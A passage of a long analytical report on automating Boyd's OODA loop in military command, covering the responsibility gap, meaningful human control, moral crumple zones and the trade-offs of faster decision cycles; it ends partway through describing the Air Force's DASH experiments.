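# Automating the OODA loop: machine decision cycles and human responsibility in military command

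## Boyd's loop and what delegating part of it means

The OODA loop is a model of how people and organisations fight. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel, fighter pilot and military theorist, described each side in a contest as repeating four activities. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes what there is to observe, and the cycle starts again. War colleges and business schools teach the model.

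Armed forces now give parts of this cycle to software, usually for speed. Programs sort drone video, merge radar tracks, rank targets, draft plans and, in some air defences, fire. Every such arrangement divides the loop between people and machines, and when a strike hits the wrong building, somebody has to explain exactly what the machine took over. That is harder than it looks, partly because most people who use Boyd's model know a version he never drew.

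### From the cockpit to the briefing room

In the usual account, as given by Raska (2025) in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Boyd flew the F-86 in Korea and noticed that pilots who got through the four steps faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge. He later developed Energy-Maneuverability, a mathematical model that compares fighters by how fast they can gain or lose energy in flight. He credited American success against the MiG-15 to good training, a cockpit with a clear view, and "fast transients", meaning quick changes from one manoeuvre to another.

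Boyd traced the loop to flight tests of two prototype fighters, the F-16 and the YF-17, in the early 1970s. His energy diagrams had predicted a close contest, but the F-16 prototype won easily, and Boyd attributed this to how fast it could switch from one state to another. He gave this account in the early 1980s, in the margin of a critic's paper, to rebut the idea that he had simply written down the rules of dogfighting. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of his slides and lecture transcripts, reproduces the note.

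In a 1975 briefing on air combat, Boyd argued that a pilot should work at a faster tempo than the enemy, so as to look unpredictable and sow confusion, and that this applied to waging war in general. His 1976 philosophical essay, "Destruction and Creation", argued that nobody can be sure a mental picture matches the world, so people must keep taking their pictures apart and rebuilding them. He followed it with "Patterns of Conflict", a history of warfare that grew to 195 slides, and "Organic Design for Command and Control", first drafted in 1982. He gave his briefings more than 1,500 times and published nothing formally. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, reports that he was talking of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. He finished his only diagram of the loop on 28 June 1995, for a five-slide briefing called "The Essence of Winning and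 Losing".

### The circle and the sketch

The popular diagram of the OODA loop is a circle with four boxes and four arrows. In it, each stage finishes before the next begins, every action passes through a decision, and the way to improve is to complete the loop faster. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted this reading in *Joint Vision 2010*, a mid-1990s policy document in which they promised "OODA-loop dominance" through quicker observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

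Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, correctly stresses that Boyd never drew the loop as a circle. It is understandable that others did, because according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still describing a linear sequence of four steps as late as 1989.

The 1995 sketch is a different object. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the collected edition of his briefings, prints it in an appendix. It has the same four stages, with these routes between them:

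| Boyd's label | Route | What travels along it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolding circumstances, outside information | world to observation | Events, reports, sensor readings |
| Feed-forward | observation to orientation | What the observer picked up |
| Feed-forward | orientation to decision | A picture of the situation and the options it suggests |
| Feed-forward | decision to action | A choice, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis" |
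| Feedback | decision to observation | New things to look for, given the choice |
| Feedback | action to observation | The result of the action, which Boyd also labelled "test" |
| Unfolding interaction with environment | action, through the world, to observation | Whatever the action changed outside, including the enemy's reply |
| Implicit guidance and control | orientation to observation | Expectations about where to look and what matters |
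| Implicit guidance and control | orientation to action | A trained response, with no explicit decision |

Boyd put five interconnected elements inside orientation: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and a process he called analysis and synthesis (pulling ideas apart and recombining them). In a recorded lecture he called orientation the driver of the whole loop, because it shapes what people see, what they choose and how they act. He illustrated it with the parlour game in which twenty people whisper a message round a circle. Everyone tries to repeat the message accurately, but it still comes back changed because each person stresses something different.

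The words "hypothesis" and "test" come from the philosophy of science, which Boyd read heavily. On this view, a decision is a guess about how the world will respond, and the action tests that guess. A commander who acts and never learns the result therefore misses the feedback that would have corrected their picture of the situation. If a machine acts and the results go only to another machine, the commander's orientation goes out of date.

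The two arrows of implicit guidance and control matter most for anyone dividing the loop. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, another essay on the same site, describes them as running from orientation straight to observation and to action. A pilot who recognises a missile launch breaks hard left without weighing options, because years of training have already settled the response. Boyd considered such shortcuts a strength. In "Organic Design" he argued that people who repeatedly share experiences form similar mental pictures, and so can act together quickly while saying very little.

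Software has both arrows too. If a filter shows an analyst only the objects that a model scored as vehicles, the model's training determines what the analyst sees. If an air-defence system fires on any contact that matches a stored profile, the match leads directly to the shot, bypassing the decision box. An investigator will later find no record of a decision to fire, because nobody made one at the time, although somebody did choose the profile, perhaps months earlier.

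### Getting inside the other side's loop

When the loop is drawn as a circle, "getting inside" an opponent's loop can only mean completing the circle faster than he does. Speed does matter, and Boyd never dropped it from his theory. If one side acts again before the other has responded to its last action, the response fits a situation that no longer exists. As this repeats, the slower side's actions fit the current situation less and less.

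Boyd wanted to damage the opponent's orientation. His slides describe tangles of threatening and harmless events, and a growing mismatch between what the opponent sees or imagines and what he must respond to in order to survive. Boyd's tactical advice was to run the cycle "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", and only the second of these is about speed. When he planned defences against an armoured attack, he started with the mental picture he wanted the attacker to form, and included dummy positions to help create it.

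Suppose a brigade commander sees reports of an attack in the north and sends her reserve there within ten minutes. The attack is a feint, supported by false radio traffic. She may have been faster than her enemy all morning, but here her speed gets the reserve to the wrong place sooner. When the real attack comes in the south, the reserve is out of position and she no longer knows which of her other reports to believe, so her next decision will be slower or more erratic.

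Boyd described the end state as folding the adversary "back inside himself", so that he is cut off from the outside world and relies on a picture of it that he can no longer correct. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, adds that Boyd saw an opponent as an organism with several centres of gravity and looked for weak points in the connections between them. Breaking the link between a headquarters and its scouts can be more effective than destroying either one.

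A machine that shortens the time from decision to action achieves one part of what Boyd meant, but it does not help a commander who misunderstands the situation.

### How much weight the model can bear

Boyd has serious critics, and Osinga sets out their charges in his introduction to the 2025 volume. The broadest is that the loop is too simple to help a commander in battle. Others see it as a copy of existing models of how people think and decide. Thomas Hughes, in a 2001 article called "The Cult of the Quick", attacked the emphasis on speed, which counts for little in a long civil war or an insurgency. James Hasik (2013) regarded Boyd's borrowings from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics as argument by analogy and pseudoscience. J. P. Storr, a British Army major, went furthest and argued in 2001 that there are no OODA loops, since a real headquarters runs many decision processes at once,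 at different levels. He also thought it unsafe to reason from aircraft design to the command of large formations. In addition, Boyd left his ideas in slides and never set out a claim that a historian could test and find false.

Osinga defends Boyd but grants that the texts are cryptic and that Boyd chose historical examples that suited his argument. His main reply is that the critics are attacking the simple circular diagram of the loop, while Boyd's real subject was adaptation. "Patterns of Conflict" pairs each style of warfare with the methods that have beaten it, so it offers no single recipe for winning. Osinga also shows that Boyd moved from air combat to grand strategy through years of reading about how scientists learn and how living systems survive.

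This answers the charge that the model is too simple. It does much less to answer the charge that the model is untestable, and may strengthen it, because a loop in which everything influences everything else is compatible with a fast victory, a slow victory and a defeat. Boyd's reading in philosophy and physics shows that he had reasons for his leap, but not that he tested it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, rests his case for keeping people in command on orientation. He takes the safer position that the loop is a helpful analogy, like Herman Kahn's ladder of nuclear escalation, and says Boyd never meant it as a tested theory. Even admirers have found the loop limited at the strategic level. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, call themselves avowed maneuverists but propose a different construct for strategic work.

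Boyd's loop survives as a decent list of the jobs that any fighting organisation has to do and the ways one job affects another. This is enough for asking which jobs a machine has taken over, but not for proving that the faster side wins.

Storr's objection is also worth keeping. A warship's air-defence officer runs one decision cycle, the captain runs a slower one, and the admiral commanding the task group runs a slower one still. A person can be in one of these loops but not another, so a claim that someone is "in the loop" needs to specify whose loop it means.

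### Command, control and the place of the human

Command and control, or C2, is the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces. Command is the authority, held by a particular person who answers to a superior and to the law for its use. Control means steering those forces through orders, reports, communications and corrections, and software already does a good deal of it. Boyd disliked the expression "command and control", which he associated with rigid direction from the top, and near the end of "Organic Design" he proposed "Appreciation and Leadership" as a better title.

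A commander delegates a function when a machine performs it and no person redoes the work each time. A decision-support system gathers information, sorts it or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. This is often the cautious option, but the system may do all the observing and most of the orienting, leaving the person to decide about a situation that only the machine has examined.

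Three phrases describe a person's power over the machine's actions. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the person's power depends on how much time there is to intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop the system's actions once it is running, though somebody still chose to switch it on and set the conditions for it to act. All three phrases concern permission and don't cover what the person knows when giving it.

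"AI" is no more precise. The word covers at least five kinds of military system, and they take over different stages.

Older automatic defences, such as the guns that protect ships against missiles, follow rules that engineers wrote. A rule might be to engage any contact closing faster than a certain speed on a certain course. These systems can run the whole cycle in seconds, but only in a very narrow range of situations. An officer can read the rules beforehand, but the systems still fail when something harmless fits a rule.

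An image classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new picture a category and a score, such as "truck, 0.91". People cannot read the rule it applies because nobody wrote it. Its work is part observation and part orientation, and its errors are more common when new pictures differ from the training examples.

Data-fusion platforms combine many feeds into one display. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command-and-control platform built by Palantir. Raska is right to place data fusion under orientation, because merging two reports into one symbol on a map is a judgement that they concern the same object, and a wrong merger looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

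Language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. A staff can use them to summarise intelligence or to draft a course of action, a plan setting out which forces do what, when and against which target. These tasks belong to the orientation and decision stages of the loop. The models' characteristic error is a fluent but false sentence that reads just like a true one.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own queries and tool calls. It runs a small OODA loop when it looks something up, revises its account of the problem, picks a next step, takes it and examines the result. An officer who types one request to an agent may have delegated all four stages without meaning to, and may see only the final answer.

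Real systems mix these kinds. A fusion platform may take labels from a classifier and pass its map to a language model. A wrong label can then reappear in the language model's text, worded with confidence.

### One aircraft, four ships

An unidentified aircraft is 40 kilometres from a warship and flying straight towards it at 900 kilometres an hour. It will arrive in 160 seconds. The same event could happen to four ships, each with a different division of work.

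Suppose four ships each give a person a different stage of Boyd's loop. On the first, a sailor handles observation. He watches the raw radar picture and passes suspicious contacts by hand to the combat system, which classifies them, chooses a weapon and fires. On the second, sensors find an aircraft automatically, and an officer handles orientation by judging whether it is hostile. If she enters "hostile", the system engages. On the third, the software finds the aircraft, labels it hostile and recommends a missile, and the captain decides whether to press "approve" or "reject". On the fourth, the software also makes the decision and issues the order, and a sailor carries out the action by turning the firing key when a light comes on.

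No missile leaves any of these ships until a person has done something, and a navy could describe all four as having a human in the loop. (For the sailor at the radar this stretches the definition, since what he approves is a contact. Press releases have stretched further.)

If the aircraft is an airliner and the software has matched its identification signal to a different contact, the mistake is in orientation. The officer on the second ship has a fair chance of catching it if she can see the original signal and uses some of her 160 seconds to check it. The captain on the third ship outranks her and formally makes the decision, but his screen shows a hostile aircraft and a recommended missile. He can reject the recommendation, but nothing he sees gives him a reason to. The sailor with the key has even less information, and the one at the radar finished his part before the mistake occurred.

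Once the officer enters "hostile", the missile launches. This is Boyd's arrow from orientation to action. Whether she knows that labelling the aircraft hostile amounts to shooting at it depends on how well someone explained the system to her.

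## What human responsibility requires

Suppose the missile from the second ship hits the airliner. It would not have launched if the officer had not entered "hostile", so she caused the crash. It is harder to say whether she is responsible for it, because responsibility can mean moral blame, legal liability or the duty to give an account, and a person can have any one of these without the others.

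### Blame, liability and account

Moral blame depends on control and knowledge. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a standard version of this view, in which a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between real alternatives. The officer had control because she could have entered something else. Most people would blame her if the airliner's identification signal was on her screen and she ignored it. But if the software had attached that signal to another contact and hidden the mismatch, most would excuse her, unless she ought to have known that the software did this.

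Criminal courts have stricter tests. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who sincerely mistook an airliner for a bomber has therefore not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, though a military court in her own country may convict her of negligence. Civil liability can be looser. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability may require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and the harm.

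Lawyers would judge her captain by a separate test, command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable measures within his power to prevent them or have them prosecuted. Because the test includes what he should have known, a commander cannot escape liability by avoiding information. But it applies only if someone under his command committed a crime, and nobody did if the software mixed up two signals and every sailor acted in good faith.

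A state is legally responsible when its armed forces breach its obligations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. After an unlawful strike, it may owe an apology, compensation or both.

Whether a strike was unlawful often depends on the precautions people took beforehand. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations, so the duty does not require every judgment to be correct.

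The duty to verify falls on people, but software changes how much they can feasibly check. An analyst can check the date of a satellite image if the platform stores it and shows it with one click. An officer with eight seconds to decide can verify very little. Whoever chose a system that leaves her eight seconds had much longer to decide, and that choice was arguably part of planning the attack.

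The duty to give an account comes with an office. A captain has to explain what happened aboard his ship even if he was asleep at the time and did nothing wrong. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, which treats responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander *has*, and deciding and leading as things a commander *does*. A commander can therefore hand over a decision and still owe an explanation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people expect an account whenever something goes wrong, and that complex technology makes it harder to work out who should be responsible.

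### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Matthias began with ordinary machines, where such gaps are rare. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded, in which case he can blame the maker.

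Machines that learn upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, and nobody can read off from a neural network what it has learned.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
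4. So for some harms it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else.

Matthias's example is a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading data on Mars.

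Matthias did not expect supervision to solve the problem, because people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. If an expert were available to check every output, nobody would need the machine. He also did not expect society to give up such machines.

The remarks about supervision apply directly to military decision aids, but the second premise applies to fewer of them than it may seem. Engineers can freeze a classifier before delivery, so that it learns nothing more in use, and a navy can then test it on thousands of pictures. The navy still won't know why the classifier labels one picture a truck, but it will know roughly how often the classifier is wrong on similar pictures. Matthias dismissed such statistics because a good average doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. I think he dismissed them too quickly, at least for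 commanders, because a commander who knows that a system misidentifies three targets in a hundred and still uses it over a city has chosen to accept those errors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for deaths like these. Respect for the enemy demands it, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Without such a person, nobody could prosecute war crimes.

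He then considered who could be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they disclosed the risk, responsibility passes to whoever deployed the weapon. He argued that the more the machine learns for itself, the less its programmers are responsible for what it does, just as parents are less responsible for their children once they have left home.

The commanding officer accepts a risk in deploying the weapon, as he does with artillery shells that may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for its choices. The machine can't be punished either, because punishment involves suffering, and Sparrow saw no prospect of a machine that could suffer in the required way. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer.

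Sparrow accepted that human approval of each use of lethal force would avoid this dilemma for a while. Yet he saw a version of it in fighter cockpits, where software was to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. A pilot who fires at a wrongly marked icon makes the final decision, but he bases it on an earlier one that he did not make. The captain on the third ship is in the same position.

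### Is there really a gap?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One obvious difficulty is what it means for the weapon to "choose". It seems odd to exempt a weapon from responsibility for decisions it truly makes, and if it makes none, it is a tool whose user is responsible for what it does.

Sparrow answers with the example of a child soldier, who acts for himself but is too young to bear full responsibility and is not fully under his commander's control. The example shows that something can fall between a tool and a responsible agent, but not that a target classifier does. Sparrow himself put the weapons of 2007 in the same class as artillery.

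Another reply is that commanders already answer for people they cannot fully predict. A lieutenant sends out a patrol without knowing what each soldier will do. This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictability alone excuses a commander. But the lieutenant answers for his own part, which is the training, the orders, the supervision and what he does afterwards. A soldier who shoots a prisoner carries his own guilt and could have refused. If a machine replaces the soldier, nobody takes over the soldier's share of the responsibility, since the lieutenant's share stays the same.

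Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept responsibility for what the robots do. Victims would then have someone to address and perhaps receive compensation. The proposal also partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because a general who accepted responsibility beforehand has less to complain about than a lieutenant whom others picked out afterwards. But accepting responsibility doesn't give the general the knowledge or intent needed to be guilty of the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that legal responsibility without the matching control may be hard to enforce in court, as well as unfair.

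Several people can also share responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe pilots who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot ought to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and later finds that he cannot prevent a collision, that earlier failure makes him responsible. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them let him down, that person is responsible instead. Designers have to make such checks possible. This division works well if everyone knows their share in advance. Otherwise each contributor can blame another, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

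The responsibility gap is real, but smaller than Matthias and Sparrow claimed. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. His cases lack a person to blame, but the state can still be liable and the commander can still be accountable. People also chose the machine, the training and the division of work that led to the gap, so it is reasonable to treat it as a failure of design.

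### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began in the debate on autonomous weapons as the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. It was popular partly because nobody had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into requirements that engineers could build to. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since someone like the sailor with the firing key is in the loop but controls hardly anything. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

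*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge. A system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact if it would report children whenever there were any and would not report them when there were none. One correct report is not enough, because the system may have been right by luck.

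A classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies did well on its pictures, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A model that recognised missile launchers by the bare earth around them could likewise score perfectly in a desert, then label a lorry on a building site as a launcher.

The system must also respond to reasons, so its behaviour has to change if the commander has a reason to stop, such as a surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably it must do this, since that depends on the purpose. They also accept that control differs from goodness. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks his reasons even though they are bad, and he is culpable.

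*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person must understand both a weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know these limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using the weapon. The commanders know they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends harm, and together they have the necessary knowledge, but no one person has both kinds of understanding. Of the examples in this debate, this one most resembles an ordinary large organisation.

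Some writers insist that a human make a decision close to the time of each attack. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that earlier control can count, but doubt that commanders can do what the procedure assumes. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six things a general would have to consider first, including whether the enemy could take over the weapon's software and whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

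The tracing condition has a weakness for military purposes because one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. An engineer at the manufacturer might do so while the officer who approves the strikes understands almost nothing. Armed forces act through authority, which the engineer lacks. Hepworth and colleagues object more broadly to the idea of meaningful human control, which they think assumes fairly simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command".

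### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an organisation has not worked out who controls what, the nearest operator tends to be blamed. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The operator has limited control over the automated system but takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

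Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, while much less attention went to the managers who had tolerated recurrent faults and the designers of the control room.

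The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a less clear example. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The manufacturer knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Still, Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, so they deserved some of the blame, though probably less than they got.

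Operators do not always become the "crumple zone" that absorbs the blame for a system's failure. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Blame went to the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to work before the press took notice. Elish writes mainly about public perception, especially in the United States, and does not measure how often operators take undeserved blame in court.

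Her argument counts against trying to close a responsibility gap just by naming someone to blame. A navy could seat a sailor next to the firing key and record his name at each launch. There would then always be somebody to blame, but he would be a crumple zone, held responsible for launches he had little control over.

### Five conditions

Anyone who divides the OODA loop between people and machines, or judges how someone else divided it, needs a test of responsibility that works for a particular officer on a particular day. The test used in the rest of this report has five conditions. The officer must have had the authority to make the decision, the knowledge to make it well, enough time to use that knowledge, and the power to refuse. Others must also be able to trace the decision to her afterwards.

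This list is a working synthesis that appears in no treaty and was not proposed by any of the philosophers above. Authority comes from the law and doctrine of command. Knowledge and the power to refuse come from the two ordinary conditions of blame, and traceability comes from the tracing condition and the duty to give an account. Time could be part of knowledge, but it is listed separately because armed forces usually buy automation for speed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from engineering and management theory. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires working means of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough time to react.

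Each condition can be missing while the other four hold.

Human responsibility requires that the person making a decision has the authority to make it. For example, a contractor's engineer maintains a target-recognition model at a headquarters. During an operation, he lowers the model's minimum score for nominating a target from 0.90 to 0.80. He knows exactly what this will do, has all afternoon to think about it, could leave the setting alone, and signs the change log. But no commander gave him this decision to make, and more people may die because of the change.

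Human responsibility requires knowledge. A colonel may have two hours to approve or reject a strike, and a general who will support either decision, but still not know how strong the evidence is. Her screen shows a building labelled "ammunition store", with three supporting reports. All three are copies of one informant's report, and she cannot tell this from anything available to her.

Human responsibility requires enough time to check each target. If an officer receives 240 nominated targets on a twelve-hour shift, with all the evidence for each, she has three minutes per target, but a proper check takes fifteen. A demonstration with a single target would not reveal the problem, because she would have time to check it properly.

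**Power to refuse.** A watch officer can see that a contact is probably civilian, and he has the rank and the time to reject the system's recommendation to attack it. But his commander dismissed the last two officers who rejected a recommendation and has threatened to dismiss him if he does the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an example in which a captain makes a man choose one prisoner for execution and will otherwise kill them all. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice. Dismissal is a much weaker threat, so the watch officer is partly to blame if he accepts the recommendation, but his commander shares the blame.

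Human responsibility requires that each decision be traceable to the person who made it and the information they saw. Suppose the members of a targeting cell decide carefully but share one login, and the log records when each strike was approved, but not who approved it or what was on the screen. An officer who approves a strike in March is responsible for it, but by September no inquiry can establish who she was or what she saw. If colleagues blame her unfairly, she cannot clear herself.

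Most of these conditions come in degrees, and a decision can meet all five and still be morally wrong. They also apply to people other than the operator. The sailor with the firing key does not meet the knowledge condition, but whoever approved his ship's engagement rules may have had the test results and plenty of time to refuse.

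## Deciding whether a faster cycle is worth having

Armed forces usually automate parts of the OODA loop to save time. An officer can use the minutes she gains to check the evidence, or her headquarters can use them to attack sooner. Only the extra checking helps her meet the five conditions of responsibility, so attacking sooner needs a separate justification, and some threats provide a very good one.

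### The case for speed

A warship with a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, more than twice the speed of sound, it arrives 31 seconds later. If the ship has to destroy it at least 6 kilometres out, an equally fast interceptor needs about 7 seconds to get there, so it must leave within 17 seconds of the missile's appearance. That is too short for any real discussion, so navies let some point-defence systems fire without a person approving each shot.

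Swarms also create a shortage of time. If forty drones arrive over two minutes and one officer approves every shot, she has three seconds for each. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that an interceptor fighting a swarm cannot refer every decision to a command centre, and that a ground robot cannot stop whenever it loses communications.

Headquarters have more time but far too much to read. The same article lists drone video, satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted signals, and reports from troops and supply networks. It argues that staffs once struggled to collect information and now struggle to understand it before it goes out of date. The article offers no measurements, but an Air Force experiment provides an example, with far less reading than a real operation would involve. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’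 experiment* reports that planners received about 20 pages of briefing papers and often forgot or misremembered them once the clock was running.

People also fall back on what they know. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger says that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software that offered him that option would be worth having even if it took as long as he did.

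Fear and fatigue make all this worse. A program works as well at four in the morning as at noon, and it doesn't care who is shooting at it. (It will also repeat the same mistake at four in the morning and at noon, on every ship that carries it.)

The last consideration is how fast rivals can decide. The Pentagon's main effort here is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the American services and their allies in one network. Henley states the aim in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, an official Air Force release: American forces must decide faster than any adversary. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* compares the faster side to a runner who laps the slower one, which again treats Boyd's loop as a circle.

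China has similar ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military writing, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already outpace unaided human thought, and that the advantage will go to whoever can act coherently at computer speed.

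These are statements of ambition and expectation, and neither side has shown the other how fast its headquarters works. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a remark by David Deptula, a retired American general, that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could watch. It also reports a reply from Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's head of studies and analysis, that adversaries may apply the technology differently and under different guardrails. An American planner who says "they will be faster than us" is therefore guessing. The guess may be sensible, but it is much weaker evidence than the flight time of a missile.

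### The case against

Speed was only one part of what Boyd meant by tempo. A commander can gain by holding her fire until the enemy has committed his reserve. Software that always ranks the same option first in the same situation may be extremely fast but rather easy to predict. Even Annett, who is enthusiastic about speed, wants armed forces to measure the quality of decisions.

A faster cycle can also do more harm than good. Suppose a drone finds what looks like a missile launcher. A ten-minute check would reduce the chance of hitting a bus by mistake from 10% to 2%, but there is a 20% chance that a real launcher would drive away in that time. Waiting therefore lowers the first risk by 8 percentage points and raises the second by 20, so it is worth it if hitting the bus is more than two and a half times as bad as losing the launcher. Most people would say it is, though they might change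 their minds if the launcher were about to fire at a city.

The numbers are invented, but someone has to estimate the real ones, which differ from action to action. A staff that moves a radar in error can move it back, but it cannot recall a missile that has landed. A general policy of "decide faster" treats these mistakes as equally serious.

The most serious objection to a faster cycle is that it leaves both sides worse off if both adopt it. Suppose two rivals each take 60 minutes to decide how to respond to a border incident, and one gains a half-hour lead by buying software that halves the time. When the other buys the same software, the lead disappears, and each government has 30 minutes less to discover that the incident was an accident. Neither dares to return to the slower process alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does what is best for itself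 and the result is worse for both.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, described a related danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If each side fears that the other will strike first, each has a reason to strike before it is sure. Shorter decision times strengthen that reason, since the side that waits for confirmation may lose its chance to act. Annett sees an advantage in these systems' ability to hasten an opponent's commitment and leave less room for political intervention, but her own government would have less room too. She accepts that the new tools do not reduce the risk of escalation or the accountability of the people in command.

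Not every kind of speed is dangerous when both sides have it. If two nuclear powers could each establish within five minutes that a launch was a weather rocket, both would be safer. A faster point defence does not reduce the time either government has to deliberate. The danger comes mainly from shortening the time between suspecting an attack and committing forces to a response, and a state can automate a good deal of its observation without doing that. But it must then use the time it saves to check the warning, and most enthusiasts for faster cycles want to act sooner instead.

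### What the Air Force tested

The best public evidence on speed comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each round, software developers spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. The battle managers then try the tools in simulated combat. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the series at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part.

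The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes three consecutive decisions: whether an object should become a target, which weapon suits it, and what supporting actions the attack needs. Each early round of DASH focused on one decision.

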